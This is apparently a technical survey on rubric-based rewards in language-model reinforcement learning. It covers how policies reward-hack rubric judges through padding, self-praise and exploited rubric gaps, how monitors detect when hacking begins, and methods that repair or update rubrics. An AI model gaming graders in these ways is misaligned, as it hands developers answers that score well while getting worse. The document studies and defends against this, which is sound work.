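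Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and tries to find when hacking began. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version located the start to within 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Real biases are also likely to be less obvious than a fixed bonus of 0.5, and several may operate at once.

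### Hiding some items at each step

In August, Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which makes a fixed rubric less predictable by removing a random share of its items from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining items, because GRPO could not sensibly compare an answer graded on length with one graded on vocabulary. A trick that satisfies only one item then raises the reward only on steps that include that item, while an answer that is better on most items still scores higher on almost every step.

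The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy on prompts from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest policy's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%. The table gives the average score from Claude between steps 400 and 600.

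| Policy size | Medical: no dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Science: no dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine may be largely due to chance. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the items hidden. This is one of the few settings the researchers ran twice, and the second run scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Hiding 60% of the items lowered the largest policy's medical score by 0.5 points, perhaps because too few requirements remained.

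Duplicate rubric items weaken dropout. If three items state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and removes each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the researchers' comparisons, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8 comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, for which they compared the later run of each method. In the earlier runs of that policy, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

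Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run later averaged 57.4%. A developer who saved the policy at that peak would have gained more than one who used dropout and kept training.

### What to monitor and when to stop

A developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because the reward often keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. Useful monitoring requires prompts kept out of training and some evidence that doesn't come from the training judge.

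| Check | Problem it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges from other model families, with the same rubric | The training judge gives credit too easily | Requirements missing from the rubric |
| The policy's probabilities with and without the rubric | The policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric | Requirements missing from the rubric |
| People or strong judges without the rubric, comparing new answers with the original model's | The rubric rewards worse answers | Which item is responsible |
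| Length, false claims, and separate scores for included content and avoided faults | Padding and unpunished errors | Subtle changes in meaning |
| High-scoring answers from early and late steps, read side by side | Repeated phrases, self-praise and other tricks | Problems present from the start |

Before training, the developer can extend the test of damaged answers from the earlier audit by adding irrelevant detail to some good answers. If their reward rises, training will probably encourage padding.

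Mahmoud and colleagues could see the curves separate with about 300 prompts, checked every 25 steps. Over a run of 475 steps, a panel of three judges would need about 18,000 calls, each covering a whole rubric. A single stronger judge would need a third as many and would still reveal the kind of decline that Yang and colleagues saw. Comparisons without the rubric can be less frequent, but at least some should involve people, because a group of models may share a preference for a certain style.

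A reasonable rule is to save the policy at every check and stop when the stronger judge's score hasn't improved for four checks in a row while the training score has kept rising. The developer then keeps the version the stronger judge scored highest. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, that judge's score peaked near step 240, so with checks every 20 steps, the rule would have ended training at about step 320 instead of 600. The final quality test should use new prompts, because the saved version may have scored highest partly by luck on the old ones.

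That rule doesn't help if people already prefer the original model at the first few checks. Later checkpoints are unlikely to be better, and a stronger judge would only enforce the same rubric more accurately. The developer should stop the run and change the rubric.

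## Repairing and updating rubrics before and during training

A developer who stops a run to change the rubric needs a basis for choosing the new items. Several recent methods revise rubrics automatically, some before training and some at every training step. They differ mainly in the evidence used to judge whether a new item is right. If that evidence is misleading, training will enforce a new mistake as firmly as the old one.

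### How a fixed rubric goes stale

Suppose that after a few hundred steps, every answer the policy writes to the blockchain request is correct, warm, free of unexplained terms and under 150 words, so all of them score 1.00 on the four-item rubric. Some may still explain the idea much better than others, but equal scores give GRPO no training signal. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls an item saturated when every sampled answer gets full marks for it.

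A rubric can also fail to cover errors that the policy has started to make, and reward hacking under a fixed rubric often begins this way. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks.

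Training the rubric writer as well as the policy doesn't automatically solve this. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one Qwen3-8B model in both roles, switching between them on a fixed schedule. At step 200, 32% of the test prompts had answers that all received the same score. That share was 29% at step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The researchers point out that equal scores can mean either that the rubric misses real differences or that the answers are nearly the same, and a new rubric helps only in the first case.

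### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one instruction at a time.

1. A model writes a first rubric from the instruction alone.
2. An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every item despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
3. A verifier grades the answer item by item. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
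4. A quality judge decides whether the defect is really present and makes the answer substantially worse.
5. If it does, a repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
6. The verifier grades the same answer again. The system keeps the revision only if the answer now fails at least one item and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid items have survived.
7. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

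In one example, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. An answer with a different error, such as naming the wrong river, would presumably still pass, because each repair covers only a defect that an attack has found.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the instruction and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The average fell to 71.7% without the constructed answers, and to 72.8% when they weren't designed as attacks. In training, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings across three policies.

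One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it interpreted "to my grandparents" as "affectionately", the attacker could submit a plain but neutral explanation, the quality judge could confirm the lack of affection as a defect, and the repairer would add a rubric item requiring it. The verifier never checks that a good answer still passes, so only the reviewer could stop an unreasonable requirement.

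### Comparing answers with and without a new item

In *Rubrics on Trial* (July 2026), Yang, Pan and colleagues start with an empty rubric and test each proposed item on two pairs of answers to see whether meeting the item makes an answer better.

For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the current rubric and the new item, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only the new item. For the second pair, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the new item, then edits it to pass. A proposed item enters the rubric only if a model comparing the answers prefers the passing one in both pairs.

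The second pair is meant to catch unnecessary items. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed item requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a two-step answer leaves no explanation, so the item passes the first comparison. But a good answer can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps makes it no better, so the item fails the second comparison.

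To test whether comparing answers helps, the researchers added a plausible but harmful item to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked models which version was better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose correctly 15–36% of the time when it read only the rubrics, perhaps because a longer rubric looks more thorough, and 65–77% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 38–72% to 73–91%. These results are a concern for developers who approve rubric changes by reading them.

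Yang, Pan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, comparing answers gives the same ranking of two rubrics as training a policy on each:

expected quality after training = average quality of the starting policy's answers that meet every item

The proof assumes that training produces a policy that always satisfies the whole rubric and otherwise changes as little as possible. Real training falls well short of this, as Mahmoud and colleagues found in their runs. The comparison therefore shows what behavior a rubric requires, but not how a policy might satisfy the judge without behaving that way.

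### New items from the policy's own answers

In October 2025, Rezaei and colleagues introduced OnlineRubrics, which adds rubric items during training. For each prompt, the current policy and a control policy each write eight answers. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes new items for differences the rubric doesn't cover, leaving about eight per prompt after duplicates are merged. The judge then grades the current policy's answers on both the new and the human-written items.

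The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general and 1,864 expert prompts. The first two columns give scores on held-back prompts, using only human-written items.

| Training rubric | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written items only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
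| Plus items drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus comparisons with the initial model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 25 points over the starting model but by only 2 or 3 points after correction for length, so longer answers probably account for most of the rise. The held-back human items are better evidence about the intended reading. Updating the rubrics raised scores on those items by about 2 points compared with fixed human rubrics, and most of that gain also appeared when o3-mini was given single answers instead of pairs.

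Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding items. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of items, some of which the rubric lacks. The training update then differs from the ideal one by at most

C × (total weight of the missing items)

where C depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing item lowers this limit. But the derivation assumes that every item in the rubric belongs there. By the same reasoning, an item that the user didn't want adds its own weight to the possible error.

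Their carbon dioxide example shows how easily such an item could get in. They describe the statement "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable quality that the old rubric fails to reward, but the statement is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. They prompt o3-mini to base new items on the answers and not on its own knowledge, so a confident false statement in an answer could become a requirement.

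In another example, a user has the chemical glyoxal and wants to make a particular compound from it. One human-written item, worth 5 points, requires glyoxal as the starting material. A new item, worth 4, requires glyoxal "unless a significant economic or safety advantage" justifies something else. An answer that uses a different starting material for one of those reasons still loses the 5 points but can now earn the 4. The 13 new items also add 43 points to a rubric whose positive items were worth 51. The user's explicit requirement, though unchanged, therefore falls from about 10% of the available points to about 5%.

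### Items based on retrieved documents

A rubric writer that can check a source is less likely to let through a false claim like the one about limewater. Before training, *DR Tulu* (November 2025) searches the web or scientific papers and uses the results to write a first set of items, which stay in the rubric throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and retrieved documents, then proposes items that reward new strengths or penalise new faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

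Access to documents made the items more specific. Only 22% of the items written without a search stated what an answer should contain, compared with 56% of the first search-based items and 52% of those added later. A model with a search tool rated the factual accuracy of these specific items at 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00 respectively, though it didn't count a claim as an error if it could neither confirm nor refute it.

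The effect on the policy was modest. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the policy averaged 56.7 across benchmarks with search-based items, 55.6 with items written without a search, and 54.8 with one general rubric. The starting model scored 54.7. In a separate, longer comparison, leaving out the later updates lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

A toy experiment best illustrates the effect of adding a new penalty. The researchers repeatedly trained a model on one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions with the help of retrieved documents). The initial rubric had one item, requiring a mention of the first paper on the subject. Some answers began to include unrequested Python code. The updated rubrics penalised this, and the code became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric. The experiment shows that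 adding penalties can work, but almost any revision would have improved the initial rubric.

To limit the number of items, the method removes later items on which all answers score the same and keeps those with the most variation. This discards items that every answer fails as well as those that every answer passes. If all the policy's explanations of blockchain contained unexplained jargon, a new item against jargon would have no effect on the next update, and the method would then remove it. OnlineRubrics could catch the jargon if the initial model had written more plainly, because it compares the current policy with that model.

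Retrieved documents also help more with facts than with what users want. They can show whether sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky, but not whether a user's grandparents would like a warm tone. If the retrieved pages contain the same error, the rubric writer will probably copy it, and the judge will reward answers that repeat it.

### Learning items from preference labels

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a method that uses pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. It trains two Qwen3-8B models, a rubric writer and a judge. Both first imitate examples. The judge then learns to pick the labelled winner using rubrics from the current writer, with a small extra reward for discussing every item. Next the judge stays fixed, and the writer earns a reward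 whenever its rubric leads the judge to the labelled winner. The judge and writer stages then repeat.

The finished writer and judge averaged 74.8 on tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 70.1 for an earlier pair trained only by imitation and 58.9 for untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles. Training the writer before the judge in each cycle lowered the average to 72.4, plausibly because a poor judge gives the writer misleading feedback. DPO on preferences from Rubric-ARM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on IFEval from 77.3 to 80.4, compared with 78.6 using RLCF's checklists.

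The reward depends only on which answer wins, so a rubric can earn it for the wrong reason. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, an item that asks for "thorough detail" will often lead to the right choice, even when annotators preferred those answers for their accuracy. The rubric writer and the judge can also adapt to each other, so that an item works because this particular judge has learned how to apply it.

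In the RubricArmor tests, Yang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade answers with rubrics from different writers. Rubric-ARM's rubrics averaged 68.5%, only half a point above those of the earlier imitation-trained writer. When Xu and colleagues tested each writer with its own judge, the gap was 4.7 points. The two papers used different benchmarks and grading methods, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the improvement may come from the judge, or from how well the writer and judge work together, rather than from rubric items that any reader would find clearer.

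The preference labels are the only outside check on either model, and the paper doesn't say that people supplied them. If they came from a model that favors confident answers, training would produce rubrics that justify that preference, and accuracy on similar labels would go up.

### Replacing items that no longer separate answers

RARE and RACE, both from October 2026, change rubrics when scores stop varying. RARE replaces an item only if every sampled answer gets full marks on it. It keeps items that every answer fails, since those may describe something the policy still has to learn. The judge then grades the same answers on the new items before the policy is updated.

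Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts. They compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that give full marks when an observed flaw is absent. They measured quality on 12 fixed measures and averaged the scores over four training runs.

| Training rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| *DR Tulu*'s updating method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
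| Fixed, separate rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed, one rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| RARE, rewarding desired qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, both kinds of replacement | 74.6 |
| RARE, targeting flaws | 75.8 |

The advantage of targeting flaws fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that their rubrics had too few penalties. Updating isn't always an improvement, though, since the method adapted from *DR Tulu* did worse than a fixed rubric. With scripts, the method had no documents to check, and the people who adapted it were testing a rival method, so the result is weak evidence about how it would do on research questions.

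GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the training rubrics and also graded the test, so the test scores may favour policies trained with its rubrics. The researchers say that blind comparisons by people also support the gains.

A policy may stop meeting a requirement once its item is removed from the rubric. Suppose all the blockchain answers stay under 150 words, so the method replaces the word limit with an item against vague comparisons. The easiest way to make a comparison more specific is to add a sentence, and the rubric no longer penalises an answer of 165 words. Tian and colleagues report that their policies still largely satisfied the earlier requirements. A developer could check for this problem by continuing to grade the retired items without including them in the reward.

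RACE tries to work out why scores have converged. If the answers to a prompt are nearly identical in wording and meaning, it skips them. If they differ but score alike, it blames the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When too many prompts have uniformly high scores, it stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer on the saved pairs, using a frozen judge:

reward = new gap ÷ (old gap, or 0.05 if that is larger), limited to between −1 and 1

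The gap is the score of the answer that the old rubric ranked higher minus the score of the other. Suppose the old rubric wrongly scored a jargon-filled explanation above a plain one, 0.78 to 0.76, a gap of 0.02. A new rubric that widens the gap to 0.10 gets the full reward of 1, while one that corrects the mistake and scores the plain answer 0.10 higher gets −1. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed rule determines which answer counts as better, and the writer learns to favor an arbitrarily chosen answer.

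This anchor is strange because the method takes the order of the answers from a rubric it has just found inadequate. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that RACE still beat the best fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks, and that its rubrics were better at picking the right answer on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. So the old order must be right often enough to be useful on tasks like these. It is probably least reliable for disputed requirements, where the old rubric gave little basis for ranking one answer above another.

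### Restoring the intended reading or following the policy

Each method holds something fixed while the items change, and errors in that anchor are the hardest to notice.

| Method | What stays fixed | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | One model's idea of a serious defect | Demands that only this model would make |
| Rubrics on Trial | A model's choice between two answers | Items that suit the model's taste |
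| OnlineRubrics | The human-written items | False or diluting additions |
| *DR Tulu* | The first items, drawn from documents | Errors in the documents |
| Rubric-ARM | Preference labels | The right winner for the wrong reason |
| RARE | The judge, and items that still separate answers | Relapse on replaced items |
| RACE | The judge, and the old rubric's ranking | A ranking that was wrong from the start |

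The rise on held-back human items in OnlineRubrics is the most direct evidence that updating can bring a rubric closer to what people meant. But methods that draw items from the policy's answers can add only what those answers suggest. If neither policy ever explains blockchain in everyday words, comparing their answers won't show that vocabulary matters. An incidental detail such as a village notebook can also become an item, as with recursive splitting. The rubric then changes because the policy has changed, even though the user's request hasn't.

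A developer can measure the difference on instructions whose writers have listed their requirements. For example, the flawed blockchain rubric has no item on technical terms and covers 2.0 of the 3.0 points in the user's list. Adding the missing item raises coverage to 3.0. Adding items for a notebook comparison and a cheerful closing question, worth 1.0 each, leaves coverage at 2.0 and gives half the rubric's weight to things the user never wanted. Both updates might separate the policy's answers equally well, so the method can meet its own target without getting closer to what the user meant, as can happen when a principle is rewritten until its interpreters agree.

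### Why scores from different versions don't compare

An answer that meets all four blockchain items scores 1.00. If an update replaces the word limit and the warm tone with two harder items of the same weight, and the answer fails both, its score falls to 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 even though the answer is the same. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because it compares only answers graded on the same items at the same step. But average rewards from before and after the update aren't directly comparable, so a graph of them over time can mislead, and so can a stopping rule based on it. RARE keeps the number of items and the maximum score constant, so the scale stays the same, but a given score can still reflect different requirements after an update.

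The remedy is to grade saved answers from both dates with both versions. The figures below are invented.

| Answers | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Step 300 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The answers improved by 0.09 on the new requirements and got worse by 0.02 on the old ones, but the training log would show a drop from 0.80 to 0.74. Whether the change is progress depends on which version of the rubric is closer to what the user meant.

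Comparing rewards between training runs is unreliable too. *DR Tulu* found that the models with the highest training reward weren't always the best on benchmarks, though reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. The paper suggests that differences between the training and test tasks, rubrics and judges may explain the mismatch.

### When people change their own criteria

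All this assumes that someone knows the intended reading and could write it down. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people revise their criteria while they grade. They need criteria to judge the answers, but seeing the answers helps them work out those criteria.

The user with the grandparents might ask for plain language, read an explanation that calls a computer "a clever little box", and realise that the explanation also mustn't be patronising. The user hadn't thought of that requirement beforehand, but adding an item for it would be a legitimate improvement. A rubric can therefore be faithful when it is written and become incomplete later, without any mistake by its writer.

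It also means that some changes prompted by the policy's answers are right. A change is right, rather than drift, if the person who gave the instruction accepts the new requirement after seeing the case that prompted it. This test can fail, because someone who has read fifty chatty explanations may start to think explanations should be chatty. Asking a second person who hasn't seen those answers is an easy precaution. Labels from before the change may also need revising, because people made them with different criteria in mind.

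### Approving a change

Good results on a standard benchmark aren't enough reason to approve a new version of a rubric. Ding and colleagues report in *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) that rubric edits which passed benchmark checks cut a judge's accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%. A developer also needs to test the new version on the kind of request the policy will receive, and to have a way to undo the change.

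1. Save each version of the rubric with its weights, the judge model and the judge's prompt. Record who or what proposed the change, the answers that prompted it and the requirement it is supposed to express. Change the rubric and the judge separately, or nobody will know which one moved the scores.

2. Before looking at the new items, collect about 200 pairs of answers from the domain of use and have people who understand the requests choose the better one. Keep these pairs away from the rubric writer. As in the audit of generated rubrics, include separate groups of unsafe, impossible and vague requests.

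3. Grade the pairs with both versions and count the changes in each direction. If the new version corrects 14 choices and spoils 6, the overall accuracy rises by 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. With 18 corrected and 4 spoiled, chance is a poor explanation. Read the spoiled pairs in either case, because they may all concern the same kind of request.

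4. Regrade saved answers from early, middle and late in training. Include some that the requester has already accepted. If an accepted answer now fails, ask whether the requester has changed their mind or the new item is wrong. Grade the answers on retired items as well, to catch any relapse.

5. Let the person who gave the instruction, or whoever is responsible for the principle, make the decision. Show them answers that the two versions rank differently, since the wording of an item is a poor guide to its effects. Reject a change that does serious harm in one group of requests even if the average improves.

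6. After several rounds of changes, collect new pairs. Repeated approval against the same 200 will gradually fit the rubric to them.

Nobody can do this for every item when a method rewrites rubrics at each step. OnlineRubrics adds about eight items per prompt, so three passes through 1,500 prompts produce roughly 36,000. The developer can instead approve the updating method itself. That means running it on a few hundred prompts first, comparing the rubrics before and after with the same checks, and sampling new items throughout training. If the sample contains a false claim or a loosened requirement, the developer should pause the updates, return to the last approved version and regrade the answers written since then.
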